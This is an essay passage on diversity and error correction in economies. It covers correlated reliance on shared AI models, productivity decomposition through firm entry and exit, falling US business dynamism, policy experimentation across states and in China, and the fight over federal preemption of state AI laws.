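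Alternatives at one layer may also share a supplier at another. Financial Express' *AI partnerships raise risks for startups* reports that Amazon has committed up to $25 billion more to Anthropic, which will spend over $100 billion on AWS in the next decade. Google plans to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic and also supply it with computing. A bank that keeps Anthropic's Claude as a backup for Google's Gemini uses models from two developers, but an outage in Google's cloud might affect both. But Anthropic's use of two clouds could keep Claude available if one fails and the other has enough spare capacity. The bank would have to ask Anthropic whether Claude would stay available, because it can't tell from a list of brands.

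Different models can also fail together because firms use them in the same way. Members of the Bank of England's consortium noted that speed, autonomy and common dependencies could lead to correlated failures "even where the underlying AI models differ". For example, two trading agents with different models might both act on the same faulty price feed before anyone can stop them.

### How much independence competition adds

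AI developers compete hard. The lead changes often, open-weight models are only a few months behind the best ones, and many companies already buy from more than one developer. This is good evidence that no single developer controls the market, but competition does not necessarily make decisions more independent.

If all twenty lenders switched every year to whichever model was best, they might use six models in ten years but only one at a time, so H would stay at 1. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, so each new leader might also share many of the old one's errors. Competition does keep several developers in business, though, and they can supply a replacement once somebody discovers a flaw. American seed companies had such a reserve in 1970 and needed it, but it didn't prevent the epidemic.

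A company can buy models from several developers and still rest each decision on only one. Thoughtworks' *Model sovereignty is not about owning the model* reports that 78 percent of companies use at least two model families, and that the share using three or more rose from 36 to 59 percent between July and October 2025. Thoughtworks advises companies on such choices, so its sample may lean toward heavy users of AI. More importantly, these figures describe whole companies. A bank that answers customers with one model and screens loans with another has two suppliers, but each loan decision still rests on one model. In IBM's survey, 73 percent of executives called their AI intentionally multi-vendor, yet 69 percent attributed the variety to business units making their own decisions. A bank whose units choose separately may have nobody who compares the models on the same cases.

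Open-weight models increase the number of independent operators more than the number of independent judgments. A bank that runs its own copy can keep using the version it tested, whatever the developer does next. If model A were open-weight and its twelve lenders each ran their own copy, the effective number of operators in the example would rise from 1.9 to 5.3, but all twelve would still share one model. An open-weight model may also make many of the same errors as the leading commercial ones. A bank that runs its own copy may have to repair the model itself, because it doesn't receive the developer's fixes automatically.

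The replacement of suppliers may also lag behind the spread of AI. The Bank of England's expert group said in a later report that it expects this, according to the German newspaper Börsen-Zeitung. The group includes Amazon and Microsoft employees, who have little reason to exaggerate how hard it is for customers to leave their companies.

Two lenders that use model A won't make exactly the same errors, because they write different instructions, supply different data and employ different reviewers. This is the best argument that a shared model is less dangerous than it looks. But if the correlation between lenders that share a model is 0.9 instead of 1, and stays at 0.6 between the others, the effective number of independent judgments rises only from 1.29 to 1.35. Changing the wording of the instructions may help no more than this.

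A lender's own records could do much more, because they contain facts missing from the model's training data. If a lender knows how its past customers in one town repaid their loans, it can correct a model that underrates them, whichever model it uses. Human reviewers can help too, if they examine the application themselves and sometimes overrule the model. If these records and reviews lowered the correlation to 0.5 between lenders that share a model and to 0.3 between the others, the effective number would be 2.4. At r = 0.6, the lenders wouldn't reach that number even with twenty different models.

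## Checking that new firms enter and failing ones leave

Twenty lenders can compete hard for customers without any of them trying a new way to judge a loan. Competition moves business toward the best method already in use, but as worse methods disappear, selection has fewer differences to work on, and improvement eventually stops. Further improvement then depends on someone, often a new firm, trying another method. Economists therefore count the firms that enter and leave an industry, as well as studying how existing firms compete.

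*Aggregate Productivity Growth* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, 2001) reviews several reasons why firms in the same industry differ and why newcomers matter. Nobody knows in advance which products will sell, so firms experiment. Some new technology suits only new plants, so an industry can adopt it only as new plants replace old ones. News of a better technique can take years to reach rivals. An established firm may also hold back a new product to protect sales of its old one, a concern newcomers don't have.

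In the reviewed data, mostly from manufacturing, American employers create more than one job in ten each year and eliminate more than one in ten. Only about a tenth of this movement shifts jobs from one industry to another. Entry and exit account for 15 to 20 percent of the jobs gained and lost in a year, but for about 40 percent over five years. Plants with low productivity are more likely to close, even compared with plants of the same size and age. The market therefore removes some poor performers without anyone finding out what was wrong with them, although the closures hurt their owners and workers.

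### Splitting productivity growth into its sources

Foster and colleagues measure an industry's productivity as a weighted average:

P = Σ s × p

Here p is a plant's productivity and s is its share of the industry's output. The average can rise because plants improve, because more productive plants gain share, or because plants enter or leave. The decomposition separates these causes, and it also works for whole firms.

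Suppose an industry starts with three firms. A has 40 percent of output and a productivity of 100, B has 40 percent and 110, and C has 20 percent and 80, so average productivity, weighted by output, is 100. A few years later C has closed, and a new firm, D, has 20 percent of output and a productivity of 110. A's productivity has risen to 102 but its share of output has fallen to 30 percent, while B's productivity has risen to 114 and its share to 50 percent. The weighted average is now 109.6.

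| Term | How to calculate it | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Within | Each surviving firm's starting share × its change in productivity | 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.4 |
| Between | Each surviving firm's change in share × (its starting productivity − the starting average) | −0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 |
| Cross | Each surviving firm's change in share × its change in productivity | −0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.2 |
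| Entry | Each entrant's final share × (its productivity − the starting average) | 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 |
| Exit | Each closed firm's starting share × (the starting average − its productivity) | 0.2 × 20 = 4.0 |

The terms add up to 9.6. Entry and exit together, which economists call net entry, contribute 6.0 of this, even though neither surviving firm had to learn anything from C or D.

The split between entry and the other terms depends on which benchmark is used. D is counted as 10 points above the old average, but by the time D is operating, A and B average 109.5. In 2015 the economists Marc Melitz and Sašo Polanec proposed comparing entrants with the surviving firms at the end of the period, and closed firms with the survivors at the start. Measured this way, entry contributes only 0.1, exit 5.0 and the survivors 4.5. This version suits an assessor who wants to know whether newcomers are better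 than the firms that stayed.

### Factories and shops

In American manufacturing, output per unit of all inputs combined grew by about 10 percent between 1977 and 1987. Foster and colleagues attribute 48 percent of that growth to the within term and 26 percent to net entry. The cross term contributed 34 percent, because many plants that improved also gained share, and the between term subtracted 8 percent. If we divide the cross term equally between improvement and shifts in share, the within term rises to 65 percent.

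Foster and colleagues found that the contribution of reallocation varies with the business cycle, the industry and the method. Net entry also contributes more over longer periods, because selection and learning have had more time to separate more productive plants from less productive ones. Under another method, which values labor and materials by what they add to final demand, reallocation accounts for more than half of manufacturing's productivity growth over two decades. In a later comparison of methods, Foster, Grim and colleagues found that reallocation contributed significantly under every method, but the size of the contribution varied.

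Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector* that virtually all of the growth in retail labor productivity in the 1990s came from new stores displacing much less productive ones. A study of only the stores that stayed open would have missed nearly all of that growth. Andersen and Holm's observation that selection often explains only a small share of progress therefore doesn't hold for every industry.

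However, many of the new stores belonged to existing firms. An earlier version of the study, *The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity Growth*, reports that much of the reallocation between stores took place inside firms. Large national chains opened productive stores while single-store businesses closed. When a chain branch replaces an independent shop, productivity may rise, but the town has one less way of running a shop. An assessor should therefore count new firms separately from new branches.

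### The long fall in American business dynamism

Business dynamism is the rate at which firms enter, grow, shrink and exit, and at which workers and capital move between them. The main source of American data on it is the Business Dynamics Statistics, which the Census Bureau builds from a confidential database of employers. The edition described in the bureau's *2023 Business Dynamics Statistics Data Available* (2025) covers 1978 to 2023.

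In the early 1980s about 13 percent of American firms with employees were new each year, compared with about 8 percent in the 2010s. The share of firms that closed fell less, and mostly stayed between 8 and 10 percent. Job reallocation, the sum of jobs employers add and jobs they cut as a share of employment, also fell. Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger and colleagues estimated in 2014 that it went from about 35 percent a year in the late 1980s to 29 percent just before the 2008 recession. It was about 25 percent in the 2010s.

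The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2025), a separate quarterly series, reports that private employers added 7.8 million jobs by opening or expanding workplaces in the last quarter of 2024 and cut 7.5 million by closing or shrinking them. Together, these gains and losses equal a little over 11 percent of the roughly 134 million private-sector jobs. This reallocation rate was roughly 16 percent in the late 1990s. The quarterly rates are not comparable with the annual ones because they also include jobs that appear and vanish within the year.

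Some of this decline was probably harmless. Before 2000 it was concentrated in retail and services, where chains were replacing small shops that often opened and closed, and productivity was rising. After 2000 it also reached the technology sector, where new firms had been an important source of new products.

### Why dynamism fell

Selection can weaken because firms differ less (a fall in the variance in Price's equation) or because better firms outgrow worse ones by less than before (a fall in the slope). Decker, Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda tested both possibilities in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (2020). They found that shocks to firms' productivity had become more varied, but that a firm's employment responded less to its productivity than it used to. This weaker response accounts for a significant part of the fall in job reallocation.

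If the variance of productivity rises by 20 percent while the slope falls by 40 percent, selection is 28 percent weaker, since 1.2 × 0.6 is 0.72. An assessor who measured only how much firms differed would wrongly conclude that selection had become stronger, so she also has to check whether the better firms grow. The result doesn't explain why firms respond less. Hiring and firing may have become more expensive, or productive firms may have less to gain from expanding.

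The economists Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates attribute lower entry to a slower spread of knowledge from leading firms to the rest. If followers can't learn what the leader knows, they fall too far behind to threaten it, and fewer people think it worthwhile to start a rival. Akcigit and Ates fitted a model of competing firms to American data and found that slower diffusion of knowledge, more than any other change they tested, reproduced several trends at once, including lower entry and higher concentration. They also point out that the share of new patents going to the 1 percent of firms with the largest patent holdings rose from about 35 percent in the early 1980s to about half. This evidence is indirect, because nobody measures the flow of knowledge, and a large firm may file more patents because it invents more.

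Demographics could explain much of the fall in the American startup rate without any change in how firms compete. In *Demographic Origins of the Startup Deficit*, Fatih Karahan, Benjamin Pugsley and Ayşegül Şahin argue that the labor force has grown more slowly since the late 1970s, so the economy needs fewer new firms to employ the additional workers. In the 2019 version, they estimated that this accounts for roughly two-thirds of the fall. They tested the idea by comparing states whose labor supply grew at different rates. The explanation also fits the finding that firms of a given age survive and grow much as they did before.

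Market power could explain both lower entry and the weaker response. A firm with few rivals may keep the gain from a productivity improvement as profit instead of cutting its price and hiring more people. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated in 2020 that the average American markup, the amount by which price exceeds the cost of producing one more unit, rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. Other economists dispute the size of this increase, which depends heavily on whether marketing and management count as costs of production. Concentration may also rise because selection is working as it should, with the best firms winning customers from the others.

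These explanations can all be partly right. Demographics is the best-supported cause of the fall in startups, but it can't easily explain why existing firms respond less to their own productivity. That weaker response is more worrying for error correction, because an economy with fewer startups can still shift business toward the good ones, but more startups help little if good firms don't grow.

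### New firms since 2020

In 2020 the long decline seemed to reverse. Americans filed about 3.5 million applications for business tax numbers in 2019 and about 5.4 million in 2021. Applications stayed high, with 424,656 in October 2024, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2024).

Most business applications don't lead to a firm with employees. The Census Bureau projected that applications filed in June 2024 would produce 28,166 firms with a payroll within four quarters, which is about one for every fifteen applications if June's total was close to October's. The rest may become one-person businesses or never open.

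Even so, Census data on firm births through the spring of 2022 confirmed that the number of new employers rose along with the surge in applications. Decker and Haltiwanger found in 2023 that many of the new businesses were in suburbs rather than city centers, as expected with more people working from home. These firms had to try new locations and ways of selling because conditions had changed.

Their contribution to productivity is less clear. About half of new American employers typically close within five years, and a small number of fast-growing firms create much of the lasting employment. Firms that opened in 2021 reached their fifth year only in 2026, so annual data that end in 2023 can't show whether this group contains more successes than earlier groups. The surge began more than two years before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so generative AI can't have started it.

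### When entry and exit don't correct errors

Lenders can keep a failing firm in business. In the 1990s many Japanese banks went on lending to firms that couldn't repay, because writing off the loans would have shown how little capital the banks had left. In a 2008 paper, Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap identified these "zombie" firms by looking for interest payments below what even the safest borrowers would pay. They estimated that about 30 percent of listed firms in the industries they studied were receiving this support in the early 2000s. In industries with more zombies, healthy firms invested and hired less, since they were competing with rivals that didn't need to cover their costs.

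Suppose a bank had kept C in business in the four-firm example, with its old share and productivity, and D had therefore never opened. Even if A and B had done everything the same, the industry's average would have reached 103.6 instead of 109.6. Most of the growth would have disappeared without any firm becoming less productive.

Other rich countries have zombie firms too. Ryan Banerjee and Boris Hofmann, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, counted listed firms at least ten years old whose profits had not covered their interest payments for three years in a row. They estimated in 2018 that the share of such firms in 14 rich countries had risen from about 2 percent in the late 1980s to about 12 percent in 2016. Some firms that meet this definition recover, so closing all of them would be a mistake. An assessor therefore can't tell from a low exit rate whether an industry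 has few bad firms or many protected ones, and has to look at which firms leave. If the firms that close are about as productive as the average, the exit term is near zero, and closures aren't removing poor performers.

Firms can also survive for reasons unrelated to efficiency. Alchian argued that profit can come from luck, and *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) makes a related point by separating the quantity a plant produces from the price it charges. It found that markets selected plants for profitability, which depended heavily on demand as well as efficiency. New plants also charged lower prices than established ones, so studies that measured productivity by revenue had underestimated new plants' productivity. An efficient newcomer may therefore close because too few customers know it, while a less efficient rival survives on an old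 reputation. Tariffs and licensing rules that limit entry can protect such a rival for decades.

Many entrants don't try anything new. Erik Hurst and Benjamin Pugsley reported in *What Do Small Businesses Do?* (2011) that most new American business owners had little wish to grow large or to innovate. Many wanted to be their own boss, and they opened the same kind of plumbing firm, restaurant or law office that already existed nearby. Such firms still put pressure on prices and replace those that close, but they add little variation, so a high startup rate can coexist with a shortage of new methods.

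### AI and the cost of starting a firm

AI could increase the supply of new firms by supplementing founders' skills. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, describes this possibility in a July 2026 speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards or Drive Income and Wealth Inequality?* Someone with a good idea but no training in finance or accounting could get help from a model, and people who can't program could build software. Barr regards small businesses' rapid adoption of AI as a strong signal of its potential value, but he says it is "too early to know how helpful AI might be to entrepreneurship".

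The experimental evidence concerns tasks more than firms. Barr describes one study in which college-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses, first alone and then with AI. The AI cut the average time by 40 percent and raised quality by 18 percent, and the people who had done worst without it gained most. This suggests AI can make up for a founder's weak writing. The study doesn't measure whether she can find customers or whether her idea is good.

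A field experiment with business owners was less encouraging. Nicholas Otis and colleagues (2024) gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI adviser based on GPT-4, which answered their questions on WhatsApp. On average, it had no effect on revenue and profit. Entrepreneurs who were already doing well did about 15 percent better with the adviser, while those who were doing badly did about 8 percent worse, apparently in part because they asked for help with harder problems. Newer models may give better advice, but this result is a reason not to infer business success from faster writing.

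Access is also uneven. In the Federal Reserve's latest household survey, which Barr cites, 43 percent of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10 percent of those with a high school education or less, who might gain the most from a substitute for professional training.

In a November 2026 talk at Yale, *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality*, Barr described how AI could instead favor large firms. The Tribune's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality* reports him saying that large businesses could afford to keep investing in advanced AI, while smaller ones risked losing market share and gaining less productivity. Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Barr Urges Preparation For Possible 'Serious Short-Term Disruptions' In Labor Market* also quotes him warning that the advantage of the leading AI companies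 "may prove to be unprecedented". But he acknowledged that vigorous competition among AI developers had so far kept access "fairly broad", and that less advanced models might meet many of a small firm's needs.

Barr described scenarios and did not measure what has happened. The best evidence for the pessimistic one is a 2024 study by Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk and colleagues, which he cites in the July speech. They found that firms that invested in AI grew faster, mostly among larger firms, and that industries with more AI investment became more concentrated. But their data come from before ChatGPT, when a company that wanted AI usually had to hire specialists and supply its own data. A small firm can now rent a capable model for a monthly fee, so the old pattern may not continue.

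Lower startup costs from AI don't necessarily lead more firms to enter, because existing firms can use AI too. Suppose that opening a bookkeeping firm costs $200,000 and the firm earns $50,000 a year in profit, so the owner recovers her money in four years. AI cuts the startup cost to $140,000. But if established firms also use AI and lower their prices, her profit may fall to $30,000 a year, and she would need almost five years. Entry becomes more attractive only if AI reduces the startup cost by a larger percentage than competition reduces the annual profit.

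The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore supports the claim that AI makes some of a founder's tasks cheaper, but doesn't yet show that it changes the number of successful firms. To test that, researchers would have to compare entry, survival and growth in industries that use AI heavily with those that don't, and allow for the rise in new-business applications that began in 2020. Concentration among AI developers won't settle the question either, because a dominant developer could sell its model so cheaply that thousands of new firms open, all built on that model.

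### Entrants built on the same model

Whether such firms count as new variants depends on which decisions they base on the model. Suppose a hundred new companies offer automated tax advice, all using the same foundation model to interpret the tax code but choosing their own prices, customers and ways of explaining the results. If the success of these choices has a correlation of only 0.2 between firms, the best of the hundred services will on average be about as good as the best of fifty independent ones. But if the firms' errors about the tax code have a correlation of 0.9, averaging all hundred answers to a tax question is hardly more reliable than asking one firm, because it reduces error only as much as averaging about 1.1 independent answers would. Startup statistics would show a hundred new firms whatever these correlations were.

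Firms have always shared tools, but sharing a model can reduce variation when the model replaces their judgment. Thousands of accountants use the same spreadsheet program, which Barr gives as an example of software that made them more productive without replacing them. The spreadsheet carries out a calculation the accountant has chosen, so two accountants who disagree about a deduction can both use it. A model that decides whether the deduction is allowed replaces the judgment on which they differed. If the founder makes that decision herself and uses the model only to draft letters, sharing it does little harm to variation.

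Cheap entry can even help correct a model's errors. Suppose the established lenders use models that underrate self-employed applicants. Somebody who knows this from experience could open a lender that examines those applicants' accounts directly and uses the same AI for its contracts and customer service. She would add a new way of assessing applicants, at a lower cost than before. She would need her own evidence about these borrowers and the freedom to overrule the model.

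An assessor can check whether an entrant differs from its competitors by asking what data it has that they lack, which decisions its staff make, and whether it has ever changed or replaced its model. She can also give it past cases that the established firms got wrong. If the entrant makes the same mistakes, customers have another firm to choose from but are no better protected against those mistakes.

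## Checking that governments try different policies and learn from them

A new lender can try another way to judge loans, but it has to obey the same lending law as its rivals. Only governments can try different laws, and the best-known argument for letting them do so comes from Justice Brandeis's dissent in New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann, a 1932 US Supreme Court case about licenses to sell ice.

In 1925 Oklahoma declared ice-making a public business and required a license to enter it. According to Teaching American History, officials could refuse a license where the existing supply was adequate. Ernest Liebmann started selling ice in Oklahoma City without a license, and a licensed company sued him. In *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Liebmann by six votes to two. It held that a state can't justify infringing a person's liberty by calling its law an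 experiment. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented. He thought Oklahoma's law was reasonable and argued that a state should be free to serve as a "laboratory" and try new social and economic policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

The law that Brandeis defended kept new ice companies out of the market. The majority's ruling therefore protected experiments by firms, while Brandeis wanted to protect experiments by states. His claim that the rest of the country ran no risk was also easier to make about ice, which melts on long journeys, than about most things that states regulate today.

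### Overlapping governments

A federation is one form of polycentric governance, in which many overlapping centers of decision each have some autonomy. The political scientist Vincent Ostrom, with Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren, applied the idea to American cities in 1961. Reformers at the time considered the many small towns and special districts around each city wasteful and wanted to merge them. Ostrom and his coauthors replied that different services work best at different sizes, and that a single large government isn't necessarily more efficient.

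Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife, tested this on police forces. Around 1970 she and her students compared three small towns next to Indianapolis, each with its own police, with three similar neighborhoods patrolled by the city's much larger force. Residents of the small towns reported fewer crimes and faster responses, and rated their police more highly. People who choose to live in a small town may differ in ways that the matching missed, but the result is still evidence against the belief that bigger forces are always better.

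Her team later studied policing in 80 metropolitan areas and found that small forces often did their own patrols but relied on larger agencies for crime laboratories and training. A resident could therefore benefit from both a small police force and a large laboratory.

### What governments need in order to learn

Governments can differ for decades without learning anything from each other. The Indianapolis study was informative because the police forces differed in size, the neighborhoods were otherwise alike, and the researchers asked the same questions in every neighborhood. For anyone to correct a mistake, the results also had to reach officials who had a reason to act on them.

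An assessor checking these conditions should start with what governments do in practice, because two states with different welfare rules may make similar errors if both use the same AI model to interpret those rules. She should then find out whether the states measure outcomes in the same way. If one counts people who left welfare and another counts people who found jobs, nobody can tell which did better. Finally, she should find out whether anyone publishes failures and whether officials gain anything by copying a success. If they copy for reasons unrelated to results, selection does nothing to improve policy.

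### Why states may try too little

A state can avoid the cost of a trial by waiting for another state to run one. Suppose two states are considering a new job-training program. A trial costs $30 million and has a 50 percent chance of producing a program that works. A working program is worth $100 million to any state that uses it, and the other state can copy it for free.

| Who runs a trial | First state's expected gain | Second state's expected gain | Total |
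|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | $20 million | $50 million | $70 million |
| Both | $45 million | $45 million | $90 million |

The two states together do best if both run a trial, because the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 50 to 75 percent. But once the first state has decided to run one, the second can expect $50 million by waiting and only $45 million by trying. Its own trial helps only if it succeeds and the first fails, which has a 25 percent chance, so the second state would pay $30 million for an expected benefit of $25 million.

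*Risk Taking and Reelection* (Rose-Ackerman 1980) was the first paper to analyze this free-riding formally and show that it discourages politicians who want to stay in office from experimenting. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad 2013) gives the general conditions. If a trial costs k and has probability p of producing a success worth 1, a state on its own runs one when p > k. If its neighbor is already running a trial, the state runs its own only when p(1 − p) > k, although a second trial would benefit the two states together whenever 2p(1 − p) > k.

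The shortfall in trials grows with the number of states. If fifty states faced the same choice, seven simultaneous trials would be best for the country, but after the first, no state would gain by running another. States could still run trials one after another, because once the first has visibly failed, another state has the same reason to try as the first one had. Free-riding then slows the country's learning, and the delay matters most when conditions are changing quickly.

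In Callander and Harstad's theory, states also choose trials that are too different to be useful to each other. Suppose policies lie on a scale of strictness, and a policy 100 points from a state's ideal costs that state $20 million, with the cost rising as the square of the distance. With the same trial costs and benefits as before, two states whose ideals are 90 points apart would gain the most in total by testing policies 45 points apart, because either could then adopt the other's success cheaply. When each state chooses for itself, they test policies 111 points apart. Each goes beyond its own ideal so that its neighbor will like the policy less and run its own trial instead of waiting to copy. If the ideals are 80 points apart, the temptation to copy is stronger, and the states test policies 125 points apart.

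Few legislators probably choose a law to stop their neighbors from copying it. Other theorists are also more hopeful. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, finds that free-riding can encourage variety, because a local government that runs a trial learns more from a new policy than from repeating its neighbor's. *On the Incentives to Experiment in Federations* (2005) adds that politicians who hope for federal office may innovate to show voters their ability, and that this can produce more new policies than a unitary state would.

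Callander and Harstad's remedy is a weak central government that leaves states free to run trials and later imposes one of the resulting policies on all of them. States then compete to have their policy chosen, which gives them a reason to run a trial and to pick a policy that others could accept. Callander told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) that this kind of central guidance is "exactly what's needed to unleash the full power of laboratory innovation". However, some states must eventually give up a policy that suits them better, and the national rule must come after the trials, because an earlier one would remove the reason to run them.

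### What American states copy

The best evidence that states copy success comes from children's health insurance. In 1997 Congress created a program to help states insure children whose families earned too much for Medicaid, the public insurance program for poor people. Each state could design much of its own version. Volden (2006), in *States as Policy Laboratories*, studied the changes states made between 1998 and 2001. He paired every state with every other in each year and tested what made one move its policy toward the other's. Fifty states give 2,450 pairs a year, because Ohio copying Iowa and Iowa copying Ohio count separately.

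States were more likely to copy other states whose programs had succeeded. Success mattered most when a change lowered costs, and when legislatures rather than administrative agencies made it. States also copied those with similar politics, populations and budgets, not just their neighbors. The setting favored learning because all the states were running versions of one program at the same time, with federal money and a clear purpose.

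A much broader study, DellaVigna and Kim's *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (2025), is less encouraging. They tracked 602 laws across the 48 contiguous states from the 1950s to 2020. For each state that hadn't yet adopted a law, they measured whether similar states had adopted it more often than chance would predict. If 16 states have a law, the score is close to 0 when five of them are among a state's 15 geographically nearest, and almost 1 when ten are. They made the same calculation for states with similar populations and economies, similar presidential votes, and the same party in control.

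Until the 1990s, geography was the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a law. It still matters about as much, but party now matters far more. A score of 1 instead of 0 for similar voting raised the odds that a state would adopt a law in a given year by about 10 percent in the 1970s and about 60 percent in the 2010s. For states where one party held the governorship and both houses of the legislature, adoption by other states under the same party's control nearly doubled the odds, which would raise a typical 5 percent chance to about 9 percent.

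Voters' opinions don't explain the effect of party control, which hardly changed when DellaVigna and Kim accounted for survey measures of what voters wanted. They also found that states that moved from divided to single-party government became more likely to pass laws their ruling party favored, but only in the last two decades.

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 let states expand Medicaid, with the federal government paying the whole cost of newly eligible patients until 2016 and 90 percent after that. Republican states still adopted the expansion late or not at all, even though a larger share of their residents would have benefited. By contrast, when Medicaid began in 1966, a state's politics didn't predict when it joined, and 26 states joined within a year and nearly all within four.

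DellaVigna and Kim don't know how well most of the 602 laws worked, so they can't say how often states copied failures. In a smaller sample of laws that economists had evaluated, they found that party had become more important for the spread of both effective and ineffective laws. Their data also leave out repeals, because these are rare. If states seldom repeal laws, a bad one can stay in force long after other states have learned to avoid it.

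Copying along party lines also makes results harder to interpret. If only Democratic states adopt a law, an analyst can't easily separate its effect from the effects of everything else those states do. Forty-eight states that follow two party programs may provide little more variety than two states. But DellaVigna and Kim also found no evidence that large or rich states introduce more new laws, so a state doesn't seem to need unusual resources to try a new policy.

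### China's trials under central direction

A country can try several policies without being a federation. *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman, 2007) questions the common belief that experiments depend on political decentralization, since a central government can run different policies in different regions. China has done so for decades. A ministry announces a trial, local governments in selected places carry it out, and the central government decides whether to extend it nationwide. China tested carbon trading this way between 2011 and 2021.

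In *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021), Wang and Yang used 19,812 government documents to reconstruct 633 policy trials that 98 central ministries and commissions had started since 1980. In more than 80 percent of the trials, the places chosen were economically better off than those left out. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of this bias to officials' incentives. For example, local politicians with good prospects of promotion were more eager to take part, and ministers' political ties influenced which places they chose.

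Local officials also worked harder to make the trials succeed. During a trial, local governments spent almost 5 percent more on the relevant policy area, and officials with more to gain from a promotion increased spending more. When the same policies went national, the extra spending disappeared.

Suppose a farm-credit program raises incomes by 3 percent in rich counties and 1 percent in poor ones, and half of the counties are poor. The average effect is 2 percent. A trial run only in rich counties would show 3 percent, and extra effort by local officials might raise this to 4 percent. The ministry would then expect twice the benefit the country will get.

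Wang and Yang found that the central government didn't fully correct for such biases. Their best evidence is that the government was significantly more likely to extend a policy nationwide if places testing it received unexpected income from land sales during the trial, even though that income had nothing to do with the policy's merits. After the extension, places that resembled the trial sites benefited more than the rest.

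China therefore has variation without much decentralization, like the dispatcher who sends cars down ten different roads. A ministry can choose where to test a policy and spread it quickly, which avoids the free-riding that Rose-Ackerman described. But local officials know who will judge them, so they have good reason to make the ministry's policy look successful. Failures are also hard for others to learn from, because an unsuccessful trial usually just stops expanding, without an announcement.

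A ministry could reduce these biases by choosing sites at random and fixing their budgets in advance, but it would still be the only judge of the results. If it misreads a trial and extends a bad policy to every province, no province keeps the old policy for comparison. If an American state misreads its neighbor's results, other states may still avoid the mistake.

### State AI laws as trials

American AI law now resembles Brandeis's laboratory, because Congress has passed no comprehensive law and states have passed their own. California, New York and Illinois, for example, differ considerably in their approaches.

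California's main law on frontier models, the largest and most capable AI systems, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, covers similar companies but gives them 72 hours. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, but it has longer experience regulating AI at work and biometric data such as fingerprints. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion, and they may not use it in ways that discriminate.

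Other states have chosen different targets. The Associated Press's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) describes a Texas law, passed with support from both parties, that requires government agencies and health care providers to disclose when people are dealing with AI. The law also bans developing AI that encourages suicide or crime. AI law therefore doesn't yet follow party lines as closely as Medicaid expansion did, though few states have passed broad laws.

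These trials have produced few results. California's frontier law has been in force for less than a year, and New York's hasn't taken effect. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, then postponed it. In May 2026, a few weeks before the law was due to take effect, the state replaced it with a weaker one, so nobody will find out how the original would have worked.

Federal legislators have nevertheless begun to copy the states. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites lawyers who think that a draft federal bill drew on the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Congress could learn from these laws how to write a rule and what companies will accept, but it is too early to tell whether the rules prevent harm.

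### Federal attempts to override the states

Preemption is the power of federal law to override state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and denying some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. According to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, by May 2026 the Justice Department had set up a task force to bring these challenges, but several other steps in the order had stalled.

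In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard for AI regulation. Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation power* (2026) reports that states could still enforce general laws against fraud and protect children, but "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". A June House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, while letting them regulate how people use the models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would also have required large developers to hire independent auditors every six months.

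Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety provisions in July as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and on November 19 Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal law would set a minimum and states could keep stricter rules. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

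State AI laws remain in force at the start of December 2026. The main attempts to override them over the past year were an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). The new Congress meets in January, but at a debate on December 1, neither the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia nor the privacy advocate Alan Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

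### One rule or many

The main argument for a common rule is that obeying many different ones is costly. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its president, Matt Schruers, argued at the December debate that some state rules conflict. For instance, a law may require a company to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information it needs to do so. He also warned that small companies suffer most and may withdraw from some states. If he is right, differing state laws could reduce the variety of firms, because a startup may be unable to afford the lawyers that a large company already employs.

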